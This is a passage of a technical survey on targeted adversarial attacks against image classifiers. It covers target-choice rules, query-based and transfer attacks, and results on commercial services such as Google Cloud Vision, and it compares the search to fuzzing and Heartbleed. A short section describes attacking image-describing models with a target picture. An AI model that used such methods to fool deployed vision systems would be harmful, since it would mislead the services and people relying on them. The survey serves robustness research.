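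An untargeted success therefore often shows only that the classifier can barely separate two similar classes, and is weak evidence that an attacker could get a bus classified as an ostrich. Two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in the harm they could do if one changes the label to a similar breed and the other changes it to an unrelated object. A study can show this difference by reporting which classes the examples reached and how highly the classifier ranked those classes before the attack. The concern applies most to pictures of living things, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that pictures of man-made objects stayed within their own group less often.

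### Ways of picking a target

An attacker with a particular aim already has a target class. Researchers and attackers who would accept any wrong class, or who want to measure how hard targeted attacks are in general, need a rule for choosing one.

| Rule | Class chosen | Work needed to choose | Searches per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | Wrong class with the highest score | One run of the classifier | 1 |
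| Nearest boundary | Wrong class with the smallest estimated distance | One gradient per candidate class | 1 |
| Random | Any wrong class | None | 1 |
| Least likely | Class with the lowest score | One run of the classifier | 1 |
| Every class | All wrong classes in turn | None | Number of classes minus one |

The runner-up and the nearest class can be different. In the earlier example with two input values, the logits were 3 for s, 2 + x₁ for a and 2 × x₂ for b, and the boundaries with a and b were 1 and 1.5 away. If b's logit were 4 × x₂, its boundary would be 3/4 = 0.75 away. Class b would be the nearest, although it has the lowest score at the starting point.

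*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which recalculates the distance to each class boundary at every step and moves towards the closest one. DeepFool does this too, but FAB also pulls each step back towards the original image to keep the total change small. The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

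A random target is a poor choice for an attacker who would accept any wrong class, as the results for SimBA show. It is more useful for estimating how hard it is to reach an arbitrary wrong class, as in Carlini and Wagner's average case.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* targets the class that the classifier rates least likely, which guards against trivial successes such as switching between two similar classes. This class is not always the hardest to reach, because an input can be close to a class's decision boundary even when that class has a low score.

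In the earlier figures for Inception v3, aiming at the least likely class left the classifier with almost no correct answers, while SimBA and Square Attack did badly with random targets. This is probably because the attack on Inception v3 was white-box and could compute a direction towards any class. SimBA and Square Attack test one random change after another and may run out of steps before they reach a distant class.

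### One search per wrong class

Trying every wrong class can find errors that an untargeted search misses, even if the untargeted search uses the margin. Suppose the input is a single number x, which starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The logits are:

- s (the source class): 3
- a: 2 + 0.8x
- b: 2 − 1.2x

To the right of 0, a is the leading wrong class. A margin search that starts there increases x to raise a's logit and stops at x = 1, where that logit is 2.8 and the classifier still outputs s. To the left of 0, b leads, and the search stops at x = −1, where b's logit is 3.2 and the attack succeeds. A random starting point therefore gives a 50% chance of success, and two random starting points give 75%. Two targeted searches, one for a and one for b, always find the error.

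*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to motivate its MultiTargeted attack. The attack runs projected gradient descent repeatedly, each time raising the logit of a different wrong class relative to the true class. In a more extreme version of the example, two untargeted runs succeed only 25% of the time.

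Running a targeted search once for each wrong class provably finds the best attack on a linear classifier if the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is for an L2 or L-infinity budget. For such a classifier, the target class's logit minus the correct class's logit is a linear function of the input, so a search that raises it cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The largest margin found across the runs is therefore the largest that any allowed change can produce.

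In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two untargeted runs found an error 96.16% of the time when one was possible. The untargeted search always succeeded if both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time if just one was. Untargeted searches are therefore most likely to miss errors on good classifiers, which leave few wrong classes within reach.

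The guarantee does not apply to real networks, which are not linear, but adversarially trained networks often behave almost linearly near ordinary pictures. Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods on three such networks, giving each method the same number of gradient steps. The figures are robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Images | Network | Untargeted | One class at a time |
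|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Standard adversarial training | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, using separate targets exposed errors on about 50 more pictures out of 10,000, or half a percentage point. This is compatible with finding no gain from fixing the search on one class in adversarially trained networks, because MultiTargeted tries several classes and a sample of fifty pictures is too small to reveal such a small difference.

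The untargeted search did slightly better on digits. Gowal and colleagues found that the digit network was far from linear near the input images, so a search aimed at any class could get stuck. Trying more starting points with the same objective then helped more than changing the objective.

Random targets can hide this kind of weakness. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers to remove adversarial noise. That network had looked more robust in earlier tests with random targets, and it still did under ordinary untargeted attacks. The MultiTargeted attack reduced both networks to about the same accuracy. If an attack can reach only a few of the 999 wrong classes, a randomly chosen target will usually not be one of them.

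### How AutoAttack chooses its targets

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use the same idea. For each picture, they target the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest on the original picture. The last column gives the total number of forward passes (to get outputs) and backward passes (to get gradients) if every attack fails. The counts come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

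| Part | Targets | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with cross-entropy | None | 200 |
| Gradient attack with DLR | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB | 9 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | None | 5,000 |

Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions after comparing them with untargeted ones on dozens of defended classifiers. With the DLR loss, the targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases on photographs. On an ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one, and the largest difference on any classifier was 12.5 percentage points. Targeted FAB was stronger in 29 of 32 cases, and the computation it needs no longer depends on the number of classes because each run considers only one boundary.

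The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine runs per picture and the untargeted ones had five. Gowal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that the advantage can remain when the computation is equal. On handwritten digits, the targeted versions were usually weaker in Croce and Hein's comparison too. Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack was stronger on digits than either targeted version.

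AutoAttack combines four different attacks because a defence that blocks one may not block another. It counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds. Its cross-entropy attack is untargeted because that version is widely used and worked best against defences that add randomness.

### The cost of more classes

An exhaustive search needs one run for every wrong class. The table assumes 100 gradient steps per run, as in AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

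| Classes | Steps for all targets | Steps for nine targets | Steps for three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 900 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | 900 | 300 |

Carlini and Wagner used 200,000 steps per target for each picture. Trying all 999 ImageNet targets on one picture would take about 200 million steps at that rate, which is why they tried only 100.

If the goal is to find any error, attacking a few target classes works nearly as well as attacking all of them. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ranked the wrong classes by the probability the classifier gave them on the original input, attacked them in that order and stopped at the first success. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, attacking only the top three targets achieved 99.49% of the reliability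 of attacking all 99, in 3.11% of the computing time. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the top three achieved 99.13% of the reliability of all nine in 33.58% of the time.

Melamed and colleagues tried to improve the ranking of target classes with a method called MALT. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, estimates the distance to each as DeepFool does, and attacks the nearest nine. On two ImageNet pictures where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

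Such cases are rare. On the ImageNet networks tested, MALT lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or three pictures out of 5,000. It was about five times faster, needing at most 1,900 passes instead of 9,727, because it leaves out three of AutoAttack's four parts. The fourth, a gradient attack on nine targets, takes 1,800 passes in AutoAttack, so the better ranking adds 100 passes to that part.

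These shortcuts work because the most likely errors are usually among the highest-scoring classes. They focus on those classes, so they do not test distant targets. A tester who needs to know whether a classifier can be made to label a bus as an ostrich has to run the search for "ostrich", even if that class is near the bottom of the ranking. Covering all 999,000 ordered pairs of ImageNet classes would require searching on enough pictures per pair to give a meaningful success rate.

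## Reaching a target class without access to the model's gradients

Most of the searches described so far compute gradients from the classifier's weights. Someone attacking a commercial service usually has to rely on queries or a surrogate model instead.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the service returns a score for every class, an attacker can use those scores to estimate the gradient. The obvious method is to raise one value of the picture slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the target class's two scores. This takes two queries per value, and a colour picture has three values per pixel, so a single gradient for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries.

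Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. Their program picks a random direction u and queries the picture twice, once shifted slightly along u and once shifted the opposite way. With F for the probability of the target class, σ for the size of the shift and n for the number of directions,

estimated gradient = 1/(2σn) × the sum of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] × u over all n directions

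In the earlier classifier with two input values, the lead of class b over the source class was 2x₂ − 3, so its true gradient is (0, 2). Suppose σ is 0.1 and the random directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Along (1, 1), the lead differs by 0.4 between the two queries. Dividing by 2σ gives 2, and multiplying by the direction gives (2, 2). The same steps for the other direction give (−2, 2). The average of the two results is (0, 2), which equals the true gradient.

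On real images the estimate is much cruder. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, which sampled only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The estimate still tends to point toward a higher probability for the target class. They used its sign in projected gradient descent, which makes the tiny gradient of an improbable target less of a problem.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" reports an attack on Inception v3 using 1,000 images, each with a random target class, and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack reached the target class for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates.

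### When only the top class is visible

Some services return only the top class and its score. An untargeted attacker who starts with a picture of a school bus can still see whether a change lowers the score for "school bus". But an attacker who wants the picture classified as "ostrich" can't see the score for "ostrich" until it becomes the top class, so they cannot tell whether a change has helped.

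Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of the target class. Their program first moves every value of the ostrich picture to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the bus picture. It then alternates between raising the probability of "ostrich", which is now visible, and tightening the limit on the distance from the bus picture. If "ostrich" would no longer be the top class after a step, the program tries a smaller one. It finishes when the picture is within the budget and the classifier still outputs "ostrich".

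If the service returns a label without a score, the program needs a substitute for the score. It makes 50 copies of the current picture, adds slight random noise to each, and counts how many keep the target label. A picture that keeps the label in 48 of 50 noisy copies is probably further inside the target region than one that keeps it in 30. The program then estimates the gradient of this substitute score.

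| Visible output | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 54, almost entirely because each substitute score requires 50 noisy copies. Both attacks make about 1,000 gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all scores, $113 with the top score and $6,500 with labels alone.

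They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns a varying number of labels with confidence scores. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they made a picture that looked like a group of skiers but received the label "dog" with a score of 91%. The budget was 0.1, twice that of the other tests.

### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, uses only the classifier's labels and never estimates a gradient. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture already labelled as the target class, however different it looks from the original. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the picture still has the target label, the attack tries a small move towards the original and keeps that move if the label doesn't change. It adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways moves succeed.

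An untargeted attack starts from random static, drawing a new sample if the classifier gives the static the correct label. A targeted attack starts from any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class. Static would rarely work for this, because Borji and Lin's million noise images all fell into a minority of the ImageNet classes.

The rest of a targeted walk also has to stay inside the target class's region, whereas an untargeted walk can cross from one wrong class into another. If the starting picture lies in an awkward part of the target region, the path to the original may be long. *CGBA* (2023), another attack that uses only labels, reduces this problem by trying several pictures of the target class. For each one, it finds where the straight line from the original enters the target region, then starts from the point closest to the original. A few pictures were enough to improve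 the attack significantly.

An attack that uses only the model's output labels can still find small changes that fool it. In untargeted tests on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change was a third larger than that of DeepFool, which uses gradients, and less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack with default settings, which also uses them.

### Both goals with the same program

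*STROKE*, which draws coloured strokes on a picture, uses the same search procedure for targeted and untargeted attacks, so the two can be compared directly. The untargeted version lowers the probability of the original class instead of raising that of a randomly chosen target. The table gives results on ImageNet with strokes covering about 2% of the picture and a limit of 10,000 queries. It also includes the rival attacks IMPACT, which places several irregular patches, and Patch-RS, which places one.

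| Classifier | Attack | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| ResNet-50 | IMPACT | 96.4% | 1,044 | 57.8% | 7,148 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch-RS | 93.6% | 1,408 | 20.0% | 8,885 |
| VGG-16 | STROKE | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| VGG-16 | IMPACT | 95.2% | 1,069 | 35.4% | 8,295 |
| VGG-16 | Patch-RS | 94.4% | 1,191 | 30.8% | 8,425 |
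| ViT-B/16 | STROKE | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |
| ViT-B/16 | IMPACT | 95.0% | 1,157 | 48.2% | 7,552 |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch-RS | 91.8% | 1,524 | 17.8% | 9,057 |

The means count each failure as 10,000 queries, so the targeted means mostly reflect failures. Successful STROKE attacks on ResNet-50 averaged about 650 queries to reach any wrong class and 4,300 to reach the target class. On VGG-16, the averages were 176 and about 3,000.

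Some of this gap comes from the settings. Untargeted runs used strokes 24 pixels long, while targeted runs used 6-pixel strokes, and the program tests 25 candidates for each stroke. Covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes about 21 long strokes or 84 short ones, which means about 525 or 2,100 queries just to place them. The gap in success rates is harder to attribute to stroke length, and the two rival attacks also show it.

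A target class was also harder to reach when there were more classes. With a limit of 5,000 queries and small photographs in 10 classes, STROKE always reached its target, in 186 queries on average, compared with 56 for the untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. With 100 classes, it reached the target in 80.8% of cases and needed 1,551 queries, while the untargeted attack always succeeded and needed 46.

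### Why target labels seldom transfer

An attacker who cannot make thousands of queries can instead craft examples on a surrogate model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of examples that transfer to the attacked model ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the data and other factors.

Whether the attack is targeted is one of those factors. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet pictures that five networks all classified correctly, and chose a target for each that was very different in meaning from its true class. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples made another network misclassify them. Only 0% to 4% of the targeted examples made another network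 output the target, although all of them worked on the network used to make them. Larger changes to the pictures did not help the targeted examples transfer.

A targeted example transfers only if it enters the region that the second network assigns to the target class, which may not be where the first network places it, whereas an untargeted example only has to leave the region of the source class. Liu and colleagues illustrated this by plotting how five networks classified points on a plane through a picture of an anemone fish. One axis followed the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and the other followed a random direction. The region labeled "anemone fish" had nearly the same outline on all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of it on one network usually did so on the others. Beyond that region, the networks disagreed about which wrong class came next.

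The same slice contained at most 21 of the 1,000 classes on any network, so a search confined to it could not reach the rest. This helps explain why attacks that take one large step along the gradient rarely reach a chosen class, even on the surrogate. The drawings come from a single picture, but the networks' gradients were also nearly at right angles to each other for most pictures. The direction that most increases the "ostrich" score on one network therefore does little to increase it on another.

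### Several surrogates

A change that raises the target's score on several networks at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of four networks, lowered the target's cross-entropy under that average and tested the result on a fifth, held-out network. The held-out network assigned the target label in 11% of cases when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 38% to 46% when it was one of the three ResNets.

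These pictures had changed by a root-mean-square average of about 30 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 23 for a single surrogate. Since larger changes had not helped the single-surrogate attack, most of the gain probably came from using several networks. Both figures are high, since the budget of 16/255 that most later studies use cannot produce an average above 16. Untargeted examples made with four networks fooled the fifth in at least 94% of cases with an average change of only about 17 levels.

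### More steps and a different objective

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that targeted transfer looked almost impossible partly because researchers stopped their attacks too early. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate within a few steps, and researchers had run targeted attacks for similarly few, usually 20 or fewer. Zhao and colleagues ran them for 300 steps, which took about three seconds per image. They also replaced cross-entropy with the target class's logit, which the attack maximizes.

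The table shows how often the second network output the target class, for 1,000 pictures and a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
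| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

On the first pair of networks, the two objectives give similar results after 20 steps, but the logit objective is 30 percentage points ahead after 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack on that pair and averaged 71.8% over five runs.

All these attacks also resize and pad the picture at random before computing each gradient. On its own, this improved targeted transfer more than the other two additions tested, momentum and gradient smoothing. The random resizing and padding keep the attack from relying on each pixel's exact position in the surrogate's input.

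More steps help because a picture that has only just entered the surrogate's target region may still be outside the victim's. In the classifier with two input values, class b wins when 2x₂ exceeds 3. If the victim's logit for b were 1.5x₂ instead, the surrogate would assign an input with x₂ = 1.6 to b, but the victim would not, because it needs x₂ above 2. An attack that keeps raising b's logit on the surrogate eventually pushes x₂ past 2.

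Zhao and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's weaker transfer to its gradient, which shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, while the logit objective's gradient does not. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their attacks rescale each gradient and use only its sign, so its size has no effect unless rounding errors dominate. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy also pushes down the classes that compete with the target on the surrogate, and the victim may have different competitors. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which also pushes down a competitor, transferred consistently worse than the plain logit.

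Another objective in the comparison explicitly pushes the image away from its original class as well as towards the target. Its targeted success rate was 54.7% when images made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, which was better than cross-entropy but well below the logit loss. When the surrogate and victim had very different designs, it sometimes did worst.

Testing only targets that the classifier ranks second for the original picture can hide these differences and make the wrong objective look best. With those targets, cross-entropy transferred best, at 89.9% compared with 83.8% for the logit. When the target was the class ranked last, cross-entropy fell to 25.1% and the logit to 52.8%.

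### Learning what the target class looks like

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) train a generator for each target class, using 50,000 ordinary pictures and 1,300 pictures of the target. The generator is a network that takes any picture and outputs an altered version, so there is no need to search separately for each picture.

Training adjusts the generator until the surrogate's outputs for altered pictures have the same distribution as its outputs for real ostriches, rather than until the surrogate outputs "ostrich". Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures the difference. Two further terms repeat the comparison on rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and match how similar the pictures within each group are to one another. The idea is that the features of an ostrich vary less from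 network to network than decision boundaries do.

This method reached the target class in 32.63% of cases when attacks trained on VGG-19 were tested on WideResNet, a larger network. The best earlier generator managed 8.35%, and ordinary projected gradient descent 0.25%. Training on paintings instead of photographs lowered the success rate only to 31.00%. Adversarial training was a strong defence. A generator trained on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached the target in only 0.56% of cases on a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against changes of a single brightness level, even though the attack could make changes of up to 16 levels.

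This generator's advantage over searching image by image shrinks when the search runs long enough. Zhao and colleagues compared the generator with their logit attack, using either ResNet-50 or four ResNets as surrogates and DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Budget | Surrogates | Generator | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | One | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16/255 | Four | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 8/255 | One | 37.5% | 44.5% |
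| 8/255 | Four | 63.2% | 92.6% |

The generator does worse with the smaller budget, probably because it produces recognisable patterns of the target class, which require larger changes to the image. The logit attack also produces such patterns when the perturbation size is unlimited. Zhao and colleagues conclude that targeted transfer depends on features that different networks, and people, associate with the target, while untargeted transfer can use features that mean nothing to a person.

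Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, train a generator to produce images that match the target class in both the surrogate model's output and its intermediate layers. During training, they delete random squares of the perturbation so that its effect does not depend on one part of the image. They report a targeted success rate of 95.13% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the model under attack.

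Rates this high are for attacks where both the surrogate and the attacked model are convolutional networks. Attacks transfer much less well to vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), the logit attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate reached the target class on three transformer-based models in 8.2% of cases on average. Attacking parts of the picture as well as the whole raised the average to 18.3%, with rates from 9.2% on ViT-B/16 to 32.2% on Visformer, which combines convolutional and transformer designs.

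### Surrogates without the target class

All these attacks assume that the surrogate has an output for the target class. If it has no "ostrich" output, there is no logit to raise. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues get around this with a proxy, a class that the surrogate has and whose images the victim tends to label as the target. To find one, they send the victim ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes and record the labels it returns. If the victim has no lizard class and labels most lizards "snake", then "lizard" is a promising proxy for "snake".

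Groups of ImageNet classes were divided between surrogates and victims so that no class appeared on both sides, and each pair was tested on six victim networks with perturbations of up to 16/255. One attack lowered the cross-entropy of the proxy class. The other made the surrogate's intermediate layers respond as they would to the proxy class.

| Target on the victim | Proxy on the surrogate | Cross-entropy | Intermediate layers |
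|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Each attack ran for only ten steps, so the cross-entropy column may understate what that attack could achieve with more steps. The attack needs a good proxy, but a good proxy does not guarantee success, since the victim model also often confused boats with large vehicles. Success also depends on the source class. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

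A weak transfer attack can still save queries. With "monkey" as the proxy for the weasel family, transfer alone reached the target in 24% of cases. Continuing from there with estimated gradients raised this to 81% after 1,000 queries. Without the transfer step, the same number of queries reached the target in 30% of cases.

### Commercial image labelling

On commercial services, targeted attacks still succeed less often than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues sent adversarial images to Clarifai, an image-labelling company. Images made on four networks received labels irrelevant to the true class in 76% of cases and labels close to the target in 18%. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. On Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues' logit attack had an untargeted success rate of 51% and a targeted success rate of 18%.

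Later attacks report higher targeted rates on Google Cloud Vision:

- *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) varies its four surrogates by removing some of their weights. It succeeded on 50 of 100 pictures, compared with 27 for the attack it builds on.
- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) succeeded on 342 of 500 pictures, or 68.4%, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. Its baseline succeeded on 232.
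- *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports between 23% and 61%, depending on the target class. Naseer and colleagues' generator scored between 0% and 26% on the same classes.

These rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different pictures and their own criteria for which labels matched the target. Google's labels differ from ImageNet's, so labels with a similar meaning counted as matches in all the studies. This makes a broad target easier to hit. The 61% rate was for "bulldog", where the label "dog" counted as a success. The rate was 23% for "parachute", where only the label "parachute" counted.

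The criterion for success is also looser than for a classifier that returns one label. The service can return up to ten labels, and a targeted attack succeeds if the target is among them, even if the true class is too. The altered picture of skiers received the label "dog", but also "snow" and "winter". Zhao and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful only if the true class disappeared from the list, so a targeted success is not always an untargeted one.

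### Models that describe images

Models that write captions or answer questions about pictures have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker usually specifies the target with a second picture or a caption. The model's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The attacker changes the original picture until its embedding, on one or more surrogate encoders, is close to that of the target picture. If the target is a caption, the surrogate must embed pictures and text in the same space.

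Naseer and colleagues do something similar when they match features instead of labels. They also trained a generator on a surrogate that had learned from unlabeled images and had no classes. The generator's attacks still transferred to ordinary classifiers better than those of earlier generators that relied on class labels.

The attacks on 12 question-answering models mentioned earlier use a target picture in this way, to make the model respond as if it had received that picture instead of the original. Their success rates depend on how closely the response has to match. Suppose the original shows skiers and the target shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach. The response "a group of skiers with a dog" would pass a test for the word "dog", but fail one that compares the whole description with the target scene. A judge that scores similarity on a scale needs a threshold, and the same responses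 can give a high or low success rate depending on where the researchers set it.

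## How the search resembles vulnerability discovery in software

Security researchers also search for inputs that make ordinary programs fail. They start from a valid input, change it, run the program and use the result to choose the next change, much as an attacker does with a picture and a classifier.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its developers did not intend. A bug is a vulnerability if it lets someone violate a security policy, for example by reading data they have no right to see. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability to get an effect the attacker wants.

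Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that went undetected for two years, shows the difference between a bug, a vulnerability and an exploit. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) uses it as its main example. A client could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for the message back. The server copied as many bytes into its reply as the client had stated, without checking that the message was that long. The missing check was the bug. It was a vulnerability because the extra bytes came from the server's memory, which could contain private data. A one-byte message with a stated length of 64 kilobytes was an exploit, and the reply could reveal almost 64 kilobytes of that memory.

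### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers use coverage, a record of which parts of the code have run, to decide which inputs to keep. They divide the code into basic blocks, which are stretches without branches, and call a jump from one block to another an edge. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), on which many later fuzzers build, repeats four steps:

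1. Pick an input from a queue. The inputs in the queue at the start are the seeds.
2. Decide how many altered copies of it to make.
3. Alter each copy at random, for example by flipping bits, inserting extreme values or deleting a block of bytes.
4. Run the program on each copy. Save the copy if the program crashes, and add it to the queue if it reached new code.

A memory error does not always cause a crash. A server with the Heartbleed flaw could leak private data and keep running normally. Testers therefore often build programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not touch.

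Random changes seldom pass an exact check. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bug that appears only when the input is one particular four-byte value. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it.

Symbolic execution calculates such values instead of guessing them. It treats the input bytes as unknowns and collects the conditions they must meet for the program to follow a certain path. In Heartbleed, one condition was that the message had the type "heartbeat request". If an existing message has the wrong type, the tool reverses the condition that sent it down the wrong branch and uses a constraint solver to find bytes that satisfy the new set. This is precise but slow, and a fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time it takes to produce one this way.

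### The two searches part by part

| Part of the search | Fuzzing a program | Attacking an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Seed input, such as a valid PDF file | Source image |
| Change | Mutation of bits, bytes or blocks | Perturbation of pixel values |
| Limits | The program must accept the format | Pixels stay between 0 and 1, and the change stays within the budget |
| Feedback | New code reached | Loss or logit margin |
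| Test oracle (decides what counts as a failure) | Crash or memory error | The true class, compared with the classifier's answer |

Both searches use feedback to solve the same problem. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as maximising a function that equals 1 if an input triggers a bug and 0 otherwise. Like the condition C(x + δ) = t, this function is flat almost everywhere, so it doesn't show a search which way to move. Fuzzers maximise coverage instead, because far more inputs reach new code than trigger a bug. But coverage is a weaker guide than the loss for a target class, because reaching new code does not mean that a bug is near, while the loss falls as the classifier comes closer to outputting "ostrich".

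The perturbation budget has no real counterpart in fuzzing. A fuzzer's input must pass the program's format checks to test much beyond them, but it can end up completely different from the seed. AFL has even produced valid image files without starting from one. Distance from the seed doesn't matter because a crash is a failure whatever the input looks like. But when a classifier answers "ostrich", that is a failure only if the picture still shows a bus. The budget is meant to ensure that it does, so it is as much a part of the test oracle as a limit on valid input.

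A fuzzer keeps a growing queue of useful inputs, while a gradient attack usually keeps only the current version of one image. Nguyen and colleagues' search for fooling images was closer to fuzzing because it kept an image for every class.

### From a crash to a chosen effect

An untargeted error resembles a program crash, because both show that something is wrong without showing that an attacker can control the result. A targeted error resembles an exploit that produces a chosen effect. In both settings, the more specific failure implies the less specific one, but not the reverse. A tester who sees a bus labelled "truck" does not know whether anyone could get it labelled "ostrich", just as a tester who sees a program crash does not know whether anyone could use the fault to read a password.

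The comparison is looser for the step from a crash to an exploit and from an untargeted adversarial example to a targeted one. A crashing input is often the first step towards an exploit, because it shows where the fault is and the attacker can then work out what the fault lets them control. An untargeted example is rarely a first step towards a targeted one. In the earlier classifier with three classes, the untargeted search moved towards class a, almost at right angles to the direction of class b. An attacker who wanted b would do better to start again from the original input.

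The possible effects also differ. A targeted attack on a classifier can only select one of the classifier's classes, such as "ostrich", and any further effect depends on what the surrounding system does with that label. A memory error can give an attacker much more power over the computer. Böhme and colleagues found two faults in LibXML2, a library for reading XML files, that wrote data outside the permitted memory and might have let an attacker run their own code.

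A failure can be harmful even when the attacker doesn't control its exact result, depending on what the attacker wants. A crash is enough for someone who wants to take a server offline, and an untargeted error is enough for someone who wants a camera to miss a person.

### Directing a fuzzer to a place in the code

An ordinary fuzzer is designed to reach as much code as possible, which wastes effort if a tester cares about only one part of the program. For example, the change that introduced Heartbleed added a little over 500 lines to a library of almost half a million. Böhme and colleagues built AFLGo, a version of AFL that concentrates on code locations chosen by the user.

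Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo draws a map of which functions call which others and which basic blocks can follow each other. It uses the map to give every block a distance to the target. For a function n with several targets, the distance is

d(n) = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the numbers of calls from n to each target it can reach. A function one call from one target and three from another gets 0.75, while a function two calls from both gets 1. An ordinary average would give 2 in both cases, but this formula favours the function that is close to at least one target. A target block has distance 0. A block that calls a function leading to a target gets ten times that function's distance, and AFLGo works out the distances of other blocks from their routes to such calls.

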